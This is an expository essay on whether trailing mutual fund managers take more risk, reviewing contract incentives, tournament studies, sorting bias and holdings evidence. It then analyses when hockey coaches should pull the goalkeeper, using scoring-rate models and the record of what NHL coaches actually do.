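Some contracts reward rank directly. Brown and Starks give a typical example in which a manager receives a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of similar funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing below the median. Suppose a gamble moves a manager 15 percentiles up or down with equal odds. If she is heading for the 40th percentile, the gamble raises her expected bonus from nothing to 25% of salary. If she is heading for the 80th, it cuts her expected bonus from 100% to 75%. The contract therefore gives managers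 who are behind a reason to take risks that leaders have a reason to avoid.

A bonus that grows with the margin over a benchmark works differently. Suppose a manager earns one unit for every percentage point by which her fund beats the index over the year, and nothing if it falls short. She expects to match the index on average for the rest of the year and can choose a standard deviation of 4 or 6 points around it.

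| Position against the index at midyear | Expected bonus, spread of 4 | Expected bonus, spread of 6 | Gain from extra risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points behind | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 points behind | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Level | 1.60 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 4 points ahead | 4.33 | 4.91 | 0.57 |
| 8 points ahead | 8.03 | 8.25 | 0.22 |

(Gains are calculated before rounding.)

Extra risk raises the expected bonus only because the bonus cannot go below zero. That floor matters most when the fund could easily finish on either side of the index. A manager four points ahead therefore gains as much from extra risk as one four points behind, and a manager level with the index gains the most.

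Lee and colleagues derived the same prediction from an option-pricing formula and tested it on 3,265 US equity funds between 2000 and 2013. Managers increased their funds' volatility most when they were close to their benchmark at midyear, and less the further they were from it. The result also held when Lee and colleagues estimated the managers' intended risk from their funds' holdings.

Lee and colleagues also collected managers' pay terms from the funds' regulatory documents. Funds with a clearly stated pay benchmark shifted risk the most, and funds whose managers had no performance pay showed no such shift. When the researchers assigned each fund a benchmark at random, the effect disappeared. A purely statistical quirk in the volatility ratio should have appeared in all three cases, so the comparison is good evidence that pay matters. It isn't conclusive, because fund companies choose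 their contracts, and those that offer bonuses may also hire bolder managers. Matching funds on observable characteristics reduced this problem, but it cannot remove unrecorded differences.

They then compared the two incentives. Once their model included the distance from the benchmark, neither a fund's return relative to similar funds nor a measure derived from the flow curve had a significant effect. The effect of distance remained when they added a third measure, based on the adviser's fee schedule. They conclude that contracts explain risk-shifting better than a tournament for new money does, and estimate that risk-shifting costs investors about $26 billion a year. Managers who owned part of the fund shifted risk less.

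This finding weakens the case that managers gamble because they are behind. Unlike a rival, a share index doesn't respond when a manager takes more risk, so a manager whose bonus depends only on an index is not in a tournament in the strict sense. Her contract gives her as much reason to gamble when she is slightly ahead as when she is slightly behind.

The exception is managers with extremely poor results, who also increased their risk. Lee and colleagues attribute this to dismissal risk, since a manager who expects to lose her job anyway has little to protect. Dismissal risk can make a manager more cautious if her job is still safe. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their fund's risk differed from the norm for its group, and that they took less idiosyncratic risk than older managers. Managers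 facing the threat of dismissal are probably cautious when an ordinary result would save their jobs and gamble when only an exceptional result would.

### Is the relation still curved?

Sirri and Tufano's data end in 1990. Using data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and his colleagues found that funds above the 80th percentile of their style group still received markedly larger inflows, so the advantage of ranking in the top fifth seems to have lasted for three decades.

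Lee and colleagues cite Spiegel and Zhang (2013), who dispute the shape of the curve and argue that the relation is a straight line when properly estimated. Most studies divide the new money by the fund's assets at the start of the period, so an inflow of $10 million counts as 100% for a fund of $10 million and as 1% for a fund of $1 billion. A few small, successful funds can have a large effect on the estimated curve. If the relation is straight, a gamble with equal odds of moving up or down by the same amount brings in no extra money on average, and the tournament for flows loses its main incentive to take risk.

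Yadav and Covachev (2017) separated new investors' purchases from existing investors' withdrawals. Purchases make the curve bend upwards between the middle and the top of the ranking, as in the earlier studies. Withdrawals make it bend the other way between the bottom and the middle, so a poor fund that falls further behind loses more money than Sirri and Tufano's nearly flat line suggests. They found the same shape with the measure that Spiegel and Zhang prefer. These results suggest that a moderate gamble by a fund in the lower half would reduce its net inflow on average, and that only a gamble large enough to reach the upper part of the ranking might increase it.

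How strongly investors respond to performance also seems to change with the market. Franzoni and Schmalz (2013), in *Fund Flows in Rational Markets*, argue that investors learn more about a manager's skill in downturns, when a fund's result depends less on how closely it follows the market. Investors therefore move more money between funds for a given difference in performance. The reward for a high rank may then be larger in bad years than in good ones, so a test that pools many years, as Brown and colleagues' did, may combine years with quite different rewards.

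## Why later studies of fund managers disagree

Economists have repeated the 1996 test of midyear losers many times, with conflicting results. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, name two papers that support the original finding, by Koski and Pontiff (1999) and by Qiu (2003), and four that find no evidence for it. Researchers also disagree about what Qiu found. A 2011 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* cites Qiu for the opposite pattern, in which trailing funds took less risk as the year went on and some leaders took more.

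The studies disagree partly because economists measure a fund's risk in different ways. The rest of the disagreement may reflect real differences between years, because a manager who trails in a bad year has more reason to fear for her job.

### Monthly and daily returns

Brown and colleagues estimated each fund's volatility from monthly returns, so their estimates were rough, with only about half a dozen numbers for each part of the year. Suppose a fund is equally volatile in both halves of the year. If an economist estimates its volatility from six monthly returns in each half, chance alone will make one half look at least 50% more volatile than the other about four times in ten. With 125 daily returns in each half, this would almost never happen.

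Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the 1996 study's test with daily returns. In monthly data, trailing funds again appeared to raise their risk compared with better performers, but the pattern disappeared in daily data.

Imprecise estimates cannot fully explain this, since random errors should blur a pattern, not create one. Busse attributes it to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's. It can arise when a fund owns shares that trade rarely, because their prices take a day or two to catch up with market news. Suppose a fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Over a month of 21 trading days, the standard deviation is 4.6% if the days are unrelated. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.1, good days tend to cluster, as do bad ones, and the monthly figure is 5.0%. A fund whose autocorrelation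 rose from 0 to 0.1 in the autumn would therefore look 9% riskier in monthly data, even if its daily volatility hadn't changed.

Busse also found that most changes in a fund's volatility came from changes in the volatility of the stock market and of broad groups of shares, and that managers' own decisions explained little.

Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2005) replied that, by their measure, autocorrelation distorts comparisons between funds less in monthly returns than in daily ones. The example above suggests why one might prefer monthly data. Year-end rankings depend on returns over many months, and an economist who saw only the daily 1% would miss the extra spread that autocorrelation adds over longer periods. Daily returns give a more precise estimate, but of daily spread, which differs slightly from the longer-term spread that matters for rank.

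Their reply did not confirm the 1996 result. According to Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues (2009), in *Mutual Fund Risk*, Goriaev and his co-authors found no support for tournament behaviour in either kind of data after also allowing for the fact that different funds' returns tend to move together. Karoui and Meier, however, list the same paper among those arguing that trailing funds increase their risk.

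### How ranking by return also ranks by risk

A second problem remains even when the estimates are perfectly precise. Suppose 1,000 managers all aim for a monthly volatility of 5% throughout the year. Their realised risk still differs, because some stocks turn out to be more volatile than anyone expected. In the first six months, 500 of the funds have a volatility of 6% and the other 500 have a volatility of 4%. In the last six months this luck evens out, and every fund has a volatility of 5%.

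The ratio of later to earlier volatility is then 0.83 for the first group and 1.25 for the second. This difference matters only if one group is more likely to be ahead in June. After a strong spring market, the first group is more likely to lead, because more volatile stocks tend to rise more when the market rises. If 55% of its funds finish June above the median, the test used in 1996 gives the following table.

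| | High ratio | Low ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing funds | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Leading funds | 22.5% | 27.5% |

With 1,000 funds, an imbalance this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An economist would conclude that trailing managers had taken on more risk, although no manager had changed anything she controls. If the market had fallen in the spring, the more volatile funds would have trailed more often, and trailing managers would have appeared to reduce risk.

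Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, argues that earlier findings were mixed because of sorting bias. Ranking funds by their first-half return also sorts them by their first-half risk. Risk then tends to move back towards the average, which creates a false link between rank and change in risk. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found evidence that trailing managers increase their risk in the second half of the year. This result deserves weight because he had identified the bias that could have explained the whole effect.

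Economists disagree about how many earlier studies the bias affects. Schwarz argues that it affects both two-by-two tables and regressions. Karoui and Meier reply in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (2015) that it systematically affects only the tables. A regression can control for each fund's first-half volatility and so compare trailing and leading funds that started with the same risk. In the example, a trailing fund and a leading fund that both had a volatility of 4% in the spring would both have 5% in the autumn, so the regression would show no false effect. Real data are less simple than the example, and Karoui and Meier claim only that the control deals with much of the problem.

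### What managers bought and sold

The example depends on the difference between intended and realised risk. An economist who knows which shares a fund held can estimate how much of a change in the fund's volatility came from trading and how much from changes in the volatility of the shares it held.

The shares of companies that have done badly tend to become more volatile, partly because of debt. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $50 million, so its shares are worth $50 million. A 1% change in its assets changes the value of its shares by 2%. If its assets fall to $80 million, its shares are worth $30 million, and a further 1% change in its assets changes their value by 2.7%. A fund that trails because the shares it holds have fallen may therefore become riskier even if its manager makes no trades.

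Karoui and Meier tested how far such effects could produce results that look like a tournament, using 5,565 actively managed US share funds from 1991 to 2010. They ran the same regression on 570 index funds and 19,177 individual stocks. Low-ranked stocks and index funds both became more volatile than high-ranked ones. The estimated effect of rank was about 16 times as large for index funds as for active funds, though both estimates were only weakly significant. Index fund managers copy an index rather than choose stocks, so the test is poor evidence that active managers gamble.

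They then split each active fund's change in volatility into parts. They calculated how volatile the fund would have been if its manager had kept the previous December's portfolio all year, and attributed the rest of the change to trading. The table shows how much more the lowest-ranked fund's monthly volatility rose than the highest-ranked fund's, in percentage points. The average fund's monthly volatility was about 5%.

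| Part of the change in volatility | 1991–2000 | 2001–2010 | All years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole change | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| December portfolio, left alone | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Trades between January and June | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Trading after June, compared with before | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

(Each row comes from a separate regression, so the parts need not add up exactly.)

The tournament hypothesis predicts that trailing funds will increase their risk more than leading funds. In the 1990s, leading funds became riskier than trailing ones because the stocks they already owned became more volatile. Their managers' trades lowered the funds' volatility, so an economist who looked only at returns might wrongly conclude that the leaders had chosen to take more risk.

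Karoui and Meier conclude that the evidence for a tournament is weak. They found no link between managers' midyear ranks and their trading after June, when managers know those ranks. Changes in the volatility of the December portfolio explained 66% of the variation in funds' changes in volatility, while trades made in the first half of the year explained 2%.

However, the last column of the table can be read differently. Over the full twenty years, most of the difference between low-ranked and high-ranked funds comes from first-half trades, and that part is statistically significant. Karoui and Meier call that part small because a fund ten percentiles lower in the ranking raised its monthly volatility by only 0.05 points more. But between the bottom and the top of the ranking, the effect adds up to a tenth of the average fund's volatility.

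Two problems weaken this result. The trades came before the June ranking, so a manager could only have been responding to an earlier rank, such as the one in March. The regression behind it also does not control for the fund's starting risk, so sorting bias may explain some of the result.

A manager can also take a risk without trading. If she trails in June and sees that her stocks have become more volatile, she may keep them for that reason. Karoui and Meier acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, since holdings do not show why a manager left her portfolio alone.

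Elton and colleagues (2010) also used holdings and found no evidence of a tournament. Karoui and Meier note that monthly returns would have led Elton and colleagues to substantially different conclusions.

Cullen and colleagues searched the quarterly holdings of 3,142 funds from 1991 to 2006 for trades that managers made to change their risk. For each fund and quarter, they ranked the stocks by how much each added to the variance of the fund's returns, then divided them into 20 groups of equal value. If a manager mostly bought from the groups that added the most variance and sold from those that added the least, and the pattern was too strong to be chance, they counted her as deliberately raising risk.

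Fund managers make most trades for reasons other than changing risk, and these trades cause mean reversion in risk. A manager who holds unusually volatile stocks and replaces a few of them in search of better profits will probably end up with less volatile ones. Cullen and colleagues found mean reversion when they ignored managers' motives, but not among funds that had deliberately changed their risk.

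Those funds did not behave like trailing competitors trying to catch up. There was weak evidence that poor performers deliberately reduced the variance of their returns, the opposite of what the tournament hypothesis predicts. However, the researchers related each quarter's trades to returns over the preceding three, six or nine months, regardless of the time of year. If managers gamble mainly in the last months of the calendar year, mixing all four quarters would dilute the effect.

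Cullen and colleagues also measured tracking error, which is how much a fund's return varies around the market's. More funds traded to reduce it than to increase it, and past performance made no difference. They report that Chen and Pennacchi (2007) found instead that managers with poor results raised their funds' tracking error but not total volatility. Both findings could be right if managers raise tracking error in ways that the test for deliberate trades misses. Tracking error is closer than total volatility to what a trailing manager needs, since she can separate herself from her rivals by holding cash, which lowers total volatility.

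### Whether leaders take more risk

In Taylor's 2003 model, the leader is more likely to gamble, and Taylor tested this prediction on fund data. According to the 2011 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, the sample was small and Taylor measured risk by beta, which is how strongly a fund's return responds to the market's. Better-performing funds took more risk by this measure.

Beta does not measure stock-specific risk, which a trailing manager might prefer. Suppose a manager owns 100 stocks in equal amounts, and the risk specific to each stock has a standard deviation of 30% a year. If she keeps only ten of them, with the same average beta, her fund's beta does not change. But if the market's standard deviation is 15%, her fund's volatility rises from 15.3% to 17.7%, and her chance of a result far from her rivals' rises much more. Taylor's finding therefore suggests that leaders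 were more exposed to the market, but not necessarily that they took more risk overall.

The 2024 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* has much more data, and its results suggest the opposite. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton used daily fund returns from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly observations. They compared funds within each of 12 styles, such as large-company growth, and classed the top fifth in June as leaders and the bottom fifth as trailing.

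Funds in the middle reduced their annual volatility by about two percentage points in the second half of a typical year. Leaders reduced theirs by 0.42 points more, and trailing funds by 0.34 points more. Both differences are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%, and leaders and trailing funds barely differed.

Among the leaders, funds in the top 5% cut their volatility by 1.9 points more than the middle group, while those between the 80th and 95th percentiles behaved like the middle group. This fits the model, in which a leader plays safe only if her lead is large. Chen and his co-authors also estimate that a fund ten points ahead of the 80th percentile reduces its volatility by 6.3 points more. But the median leader was 1.5 points ahead, and only one leader in twenty was more than 3.4 points ahead. By the same estimate, a leader 3.4 points ahead would cut its volatility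 by about 1.1 points more than the median leader.

Leading funds became more cautious as the year went on. By December, the top fifth had reduced its volatility by 0.82 points more than the middle group, and cuts had spread to funds between the 90th and 95th percentiles. But the extra caution of trailing funds faded, and they became indistinguishable from the middle group.

Mean reversion could explain part of these results. Funds near the top or bottom of a ranking have typically had unusually volatile returns. If their volatility then returns to normal, they will appear to become more cautious. Chen and his co-authors reply that a longer lead reduced risk by much more than an equally long deficit did, so some of the leaders' caution was probably deliberate. Their model does not predict that trailing funds will reduce risk, and they suggest that the managers of these funds may have been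 afraid of losing their jobs.

### Rising and falling markets

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, tested that explanation directly. They argue that a trailing manager has reason to gamble, because a high rank would bring in new money and a bonus, but also reason to be careful, because a very poor result could cost her the job.

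Which motive is stronger should depend on the market. When share prices rise, investors put a lot of new money into funds, bonuses are large, and dismissed managers can find work at newly opened funds. When prices fall, little new money arrives, companies close their weakest funds, and dismissals increase. Kempf and colleagues therefore predicted that, relative to leading managers, trailing managers would raise their risk in rising markets and lower it in falling ones.

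They examined 18,924 yearly observations of US share funds from 1980 to 2003 and measured intended risk from holdings. They calculated how volatile the portfolio a fund held in the second half of the year would have been between January and June, then compared that with the volatility of the portfolio the fund actually held in those months. Both figures use the same stock returns, so a change in the stock market's volatility cannot affect the comparison.

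The market was down at midyear in seven of the 24 years (1982, 1984, 1992, 1994, 2000, 2001 and 2002). As predicted, the results for those years differed from the results for the other 17.

| | Market up at midyear | Market down at midyear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailing funds with an above-median increase in intended risk | 55% | 41% |
| Leading funds with an above-median increase in intended risk | 45% | 58% |
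| Change in intended risk, lowest-ranked fund minus highest-ranked | +0.9 points | −1.6 points |

The average fund's volatility was about 15%, so the effects in the last row equal 6% of average volatility in rising markets and 11% in falling ones. When Kempf and colleagues combined all 24 years, these two effects cancelled out and rank had no effect, but an economist who studied only the late 1980s would probably have found a tournament effect.

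The strength of the market also mattered. For each additional percentage point the market had gained by midyear, the lowest-ranked fund's risk rose by about 0.1 points more relative to the highest-ranked fund's. This relation explains about half of the year-to-year variation in the rank effect.

Kempf and colleagues use these results to explain why the 1996 study found a tournament effect from 1986 to 1991 but not from 1980 to 1985. The market was up at midyear in all six of the later years, but also in four of the six earlier ones, so the periods differ too little to support this explanation. Even in the later period, their yearly regressions show a significant effect in the predicted direction only in 1987, 1989 and 1991, and a significant effect in the opposite direction in 1988.

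Sorting bias is a more serious difficulty, because it would produce the same reversal. Volatile funds tend to lead in rising markets and trail in falling ones. If each fund's risk then moves back towards the average, trailing funds will seem to raise their risk in good years and lower it in bad ones, even if no manager is worried about her job. Holdings data don't remove the problem, because ordinary trades also push a fund's risk towards the average.

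Kempf and colleagues partly dealt with this. When they controlled for each fund's first-half risk and several other characteristics, the effect was 0.7 points in rising markets and 1.5 points in falling ones, only slightly smaller than before. They also found that managers reduced their risk when their stocks proved more volatile than intended, but did not raise it when their stocks proved calmer. This suggests managers were keeping within risk limits. In a rising market, leaders would hit those limits more often, which would make trailing managers look bold by comparison. The main result also held when they controlled for this. The two-by-two comparison in the table has no such controls, so the regressions are better evidence.

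It is less clear that fear of dismissal causes the caution in falling markets. Managers with long careers have established reputations and may be close to retirement, so they should worry less about their jobs. For 1992 to 2003, Kempf and colleagues compared managers with above-average and below-average experience. In rising markets, experienced managers responded to their rank about half as strongly as the others. In falling markets, the two groups did not differ. The researchers infer that experienced managers still care about keeping their jobs. That is possible, but the comparison did not show the lower caution expected of managers with less to fear.

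Jans and Otten found similarly unstable behaviour among British funds. That suggests the disagreement isn't limited to American data, but we can't tell from it whether the instability comes from managers' motives or from sorting bias.

### When the job is already lost

Dismissal risk makes a manager cautious only if caution would save her job. Hu, Kale, Pagani and Subramaniam (2008) suggest that a manager with extremely bad results may "gamble for resurrection". Kempf and colleagues doubt that this is common, because a manager also has to think about her next job, and a catastrophic result could destroy her reputation and end her career in the industry.

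Hedge funds, private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, illustrate the trade-off well because their contracts commonly include performance fees. A typical contract gives the manager 20% of profits, but only once the fund has passed its previous peak value, or high-water mark. A manager below the mark is not in a tournament, because she is trailing her fund's own peak rather than a rival, but she has a similar reason to gamble.

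Suppose a fund peaked at $100 million and has fallen to $90 million, and the company will close it if it ends the year below $70 million. The manager can choose between two portfolios that each have an expected gain of zero, one with a standard deviation of $10 million and the other with a standard deviation of $20 million.

| | Standard deviation of $10 million | Standard deviation of $20 million |
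| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected performance fee | $0.17 million | $0.79 million |
| Chance of closure | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The riskier portfolio raises her expected fee by $0.62 million and the chance of closure by 13.6 percentage points. She should choose it only if keeping the fund open is worth less than about $4.6 million to her. A manager who expects years of future fees would probably choose the safer portfolio.

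If the fund has instead fallen to $65 million, it will close unless it gains at least $5 million. The riskier portfolio raises its chance of surviving from 31% to 40% and also raises the manager's small chance of earning a fee, so she should gamble however much she values the job. The threat of closure therefore discourages risk-taking by a manager who is safely above the threshold and encourages it in one who has fallen below. Researchers who group both managers together as trailing could easily find no effect on risk-taking.

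### How much difference the risk makes

The estimates from the larger studies are easier to compare when expressed as a share of the average fund's volatility. A positive figure means that trailing funds raised their risk relative to leaders.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in risk change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kempf and colleagues, rising markets, 1980–2003 | Lowest rank against highest, intended risk | +6% |
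| Kempf and colleagues, falling markets, 1980–2003 | Lowest rank against highest, intended risk | −11% |
| Karoui and Meier, 1991–2010 | Lowest rank against highest, realised risk | +12% |
| *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, 1999–2022 | Bottom fifth against top fifth, realised risk | +0.4% |

The third figure is only weakly significant and includes changes in the stocks' own volatility. The fourth combines rising and falling years, and would be about 4% if it compared December with the first half of the year.

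The best-supported claim is that trailing managers increase their risk relative to leaders in years when the market has risen by June, and reduce it relative to leaders when the market has fallen. Changes by either group could produce this difference, and daily data since 1999 suggest that leaders do much of the adjusting. Schwarz's corrected test is the main evidence that trailing managers themselves take more risk.

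Extra risk of this size also does little to help a manager catch up. If she trails a rival by one standard deviation of the difference between their results, she has a 15.9% chance of finishing ahead. Increasing that standard deviation by 6% raises her chance to 17.3%. By comparison, a hockey coach who pulls his goalkeeper with two minutes left more than doubles his team's chance of tying the game.

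## Pulling the goalie in ice hockey

A hockey coach whose team is behind faces a simpler problem than a fund manager who is behind at midyear. The coach knows the score and the time left, and has one well-known gamble, pulling the goalie.

A hockey game lasts 60 minutes, and each team normally has five skaters and a goalkeeper on the ice. The rulebook allows each team six players but does not require one of them to be a goalkeeper, as Deseret News' *Why do hockey teams pull the goalie* (2025) explains. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper can therefore attack with six skaters against five.

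Pulling the goalie dates from a 1931 playoff game, when Art Ross of the Boston Bruins tried it with his team a goal down and a minute left. Nobody scored and Boston lost. Not every coach adopted the tactic. At the 1980 Olympics, the Soviet team trailed the United States 4–3 for the last ten minutes, and its coach, Viktor Tikhonov, left his goalkeeper in. One of his players later said that the team never practised the move because Tikhonov did not believe in it.

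In the National Hockey League (NHL), a win earns 2 points and a loss in normal time earns 0. If the score is tied after 60 minutes, the teams play on and the loser gets 1 point. Asness and Brown assume that each team has an even chance of winning from there, so they value a tie at the end of normal time at 1.5 points.

### Working back from the final whistle

Asness and Brown ask when a trailing team should pull its goalie. They use the ten-second scoring rates from the earlier example, which are 0.65% for each team at even strength, and 1.97% for the trailing team and 4.30% for its opponent once the goalie is off. They use dynamic programming, working backward from the last decision and using each answer to solve the decision before it.

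Suppose a team is one goal down with ten seconds left, and tying the game is worth an expected 1.5 points. The team's chance of scoring is 0.0197 if it pulls the goalkeeper and 0.0065 if it doesn't. It should pull him, because that raises its expected points from 0.0065 × 1.5 = 0.010 to 0.0197 × 1.5 = 0.030.

Now go back to 20 seconds. If the goalkeeper comes off, three things can happen in the next ten seconds:

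- The team scores (1.97%). It is level with ten seconds left, which is worth 1.49 points, because either side could still score again.
- The opponent scores (4.30%). The team is two down with ten seconds left, which is worth nothing.
- Nobody scores (93.73%). The team is one down with ten seconds left, which is worth the 0.030 points above.

Weighting each value by its probability gives an expected 0.057 points. If the coach waits ten seconds and then pulls the goalie, the same calculation with the even-strength rates gives 0.039. Repeating this calculation gives the value of each choice at any earlier time.

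| Time left, one goal down | Never pull | Wait ten seconds, then pull | Pull now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| 30 seconds | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.083 |
| 60 seconds | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.150 |

(Figures are expected points.)

For a team one goal down, the advantage of pulling the goalkeeper immediately rather than waiting ten seconds is 0.020 points in the final seconds and 0.013 points with a minute left. It falls to zero between 6:10 and 6:20 remaining, so the best time to pull the goalkeeper is with 6:10 left.

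Playing ten seconds without a goalkeeper adds 1.32 percentage points to a trailing team's chance of equalising and 3.65 to its chance of conceding. This is worthwhile as long as the team would gain at least 2.8 times as much from an equaliser as it would lose by conceding. With a minute left, the team gains 1.34 points from an equaliser and loses 0.12 by conceding, a ratio of 11. With 6:10 left, the figures are 0.92 and 0.33, and the ratio is 2.8. A team one goal down with that much time left has more to lose by conceding, because it may still equalise with its goalkeeper in place.

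If a trailing team keeps its goalkeeper for the last minute, the chance that nobody scores in the six intervals is 0.987⁶, or 92.4%, and each team has a 3.8% chance of scoring the next goal. Without him, the chance that nobody scores is 0.9373⁶, or 67.8%. The trailing team gets 1.97/6.27 of the remainder, which is 10.1%, and its opponent gets 22.1%. Pulling the goalkeeper makes the team almost six times as likely to concede, but only the rise in its own chance of scoring, from 3.8% to 10.1%, affects its points much.

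In Asness and Brown's model, a team that is two goals down should pull its goalkeeper with 13:00 left. If it scores, it should put him back, then pull him again with 6:10 left if it is still one goal behind. A team that is three goals down should pull him with 23:40 left, during the second of the three periods, though Asness and Brown admit that such early moves stretch the model's assumptions. They estimate that a team following these rules would gain about four points over an 82-game season compared with one that never pulled its goalkeeper. Two teams that missed the playoffs in 2015–16 would have qualified with four more points.

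With 4:20 left, following the model is worth 0.18 points more than never pulling the goalkeeper. Coaches already pull the goalkeeper, so the gain over current practice is smaller, but waiting until the last minute captures only about 0.07 of those 0.18 points.

### Checking the rates

The best time to pull the goalie depends heavily on the scoring rates, and Asness and Brown got them wrong at first. Their March 2018 draft used 1.18% and 2.58%, which gave a best time of 5:40. The statistician Michael Lopez caught the error, and the October draft has the corrected figures. But it still says teams played 2,206 minutes with an empty net in 2015–16. At 4.30% per ten seconds, that would mean about 570 empty-net goals, while the season record stood at 476 until 2024–25, according to the NHL report *NHL GMs encouraged by lots of offense, parity*, so the 4.30% rate and the 2,206 minutes cannot both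 be right.

*A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, a later article by Zaman and Tan in the statistics magazine CHANCE, uses the same three rates. It takes them from Asness and Brown, so the match is not independent evidence that the rates are right.

Beaudoin and Swartz (2010) compiled their own record of every NHL game in 2007–08 for *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, which provides an independent check on these figures. Teams with six attackers against five scored once every 8.5 minutes, or 1.96% per ten seconds, almost exactly the corrected figure. The even-strength rate was also close, at 0.61%. But teams without a goalkeeper conceded about once every 2.8 minutes, or 5.9% per ten seconds, well above 4.30%.

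Newer figures also support the higher number. Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies* counted 37 goals conceded in 98 minutes of empty-net play in games involving the Edmonton Oilers, or 6.3% per ten seconds. In the first 1,064 games of 2024–25, teams scored 432 empty-net goals, and the net was empty for an average of 1:13 in the last ten minutes. If that average covers every game, the rate was 5.6%. The trailing team's scoring rate may be slightly lower than 1.97%. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) puts it at just under 6.5 goals an hour over seven seasons, or 1.8% per ten seconds.

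Running the same backward calculation with these rates changes the advice for a team one goal down.

| Trailing team scores, per ten seconds | Opponent scores, per ten seconds | Best time to pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.97% | 4.30% | 6:10 |
| 1.97% | 5.9% | about 4:00 |
| 1.8% | 5.9% | about 3:30 |

So 6:10 is probably too early, and three and a half to four minutes is a safer estimate for an average team.

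### Other models

In 1976, Donald Morrison published the first analysis of when to pull the goalie. He concluded that a team should do it with 2:30 left, according to Zone Coverage's *Why does Dean Evason pull the goalie so early in games*. Beaudoin and Swartz point out a major flaw in his analysis, which compared pulling the goalie at a given moment with never pulling him and left out the option of pulling him later. Morrison and a co-author corrected this in 1986.

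That omission can change the decision. At Asness and Brown's scoring rates, a team one goal down with 12 minutes left has a 30.5% chance of scoring the next goal if it never pulls its goalkeeper, 31.1% if it pulls him immediately, and 36.4% if it waits until 6:10 remains. Someone who compared only the first two options would pull him immediately.

Studies from the 1980s mostly concluded that a trailing team should pull its goalie with two to three minutes left. Teams then averaged nearly four goals a game, against about three in 2018, and the estimated rate of scoring into an empty net was much higher. Both differences favor pulling the goalie later. When goals come quickly, a trailing team has less need to take a risk to get one. Asness and Brown find that if every scoring rate doubled, the best time would fall to about three minutes remaining, and if every rate halved, it would rise to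 over twelve.

Beaudoin and Swartz simulated games instead of solving equations, which let them include penalties. A player who breaks a rule usually sits out for two minutes while his team plays a skater short. In 2007–08, when a team had pulled its goalkeeper, referees called 84 penalties on the team defending its lead and 44 on the team attacking. Asness and Brown's model has no penalties, so it leaves out this benefit of pulling the goalkeeper. But a coach who waits may also get a penalty in his favour, without taking any risk. This is the main reason Beaudoin and Swartz recommend waiting longer than Asness and Brown do when both teams are at full strength.

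Beaudoin and Swartz simulated 150 million games for each scenario. An away team one goal down with three minutes left averaged 0.253 points if it pulled its goalie immediately and kept him off until it tied the game, and 0.205 if it waited as long as coaches did that season. A home team two goals down with six minutes left averaged 0.080 points with the best strategy they tried and 0.051 with the usual strategy. Over a season, pulling the goalie whenever the team trailed with under three minutes left gained a team one point, and a more aggressive plan gained one and a half. These gains are smaller than Asness and Brown's four points because Beaudoin and Swartz measured them against what coaches actually did.

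Zaman and Tan also account for the position of the puck. They assume that a team starting an attack at the opponent's end cannot concede in the next ten seconds, and that the puck's position is unknown after that. They also assume that a coach who pulls his goalkeeper must wait a minute, the average time between stoppages, to put him back. Under these assumptions, a coach whose team is one goal down should pull the goalkeeper with up to 9:10 left if play is restarting near the opponent's net, with up to 5:30 left if the puck is in the middle of the ice, and only in the last ten seconds if it is near his own net.

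The direction of these results is surely right, but their sizes are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the coach could get his goalkeeper back in 20 seconds, the 9:10 figure would become 15:00. The model also uses the 4.30% conceding rate, so all its times for pulling early are probably too early.

### What coaches do

In 2007–08, NHL coaches typically pulled the goalkeeper with a minute left when one goal down and with a minute and a half left when two down. Andy Murray, then coach of the St. Louis Blues, described almost the same rule of thumb to reporters.

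NHL teams have since slowly begun to pull their goalies earlier. Hockey Graphs found that the average time for one-goal deficits moved about 30 seconds earlier between 2013–14 and 2019–20. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) cites figures from the analyst Meghan Hall showing that teams pulled their goalies with 1:13 left in the game in 2013–14, a peak of 1:46 in 2019–20, and 1:37 in the following season up to March 2021.

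Press reports often suggest a bigger change. Yost (2018), in *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders*, put the average at about two minutes left in the opening weeks of 2018–19. iNFOnews reported that same season, in *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*, that teams were often doing it with about three minutes left. Hall's peak of 1:46 came a year later, so neither figure can have held for the whole of 2018–19. Reporters probably pay more attention to early pulls than to ordinary ones.

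Evidence since 2021 is less direct. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* (2024) found that empty-net goals grew from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in 2024–25, a season that ended with by far the most empty-net goals in the league's history. Nets must be empty for longer, although we can't tell from the figure when coaches pull the goalkeeper. Lambert (2026), a former assistant coach with three NHL teams, wrote that teams were pulling the goalkeeper earlier because of analytics. Lambert considered it better for a team one goal down to do so with 2:30 left than in the final minute, and justified for a team two goals down to do so with 4:00 to 4:30 left. These times are advice, and the average coach may well pull the goalkeeper later.

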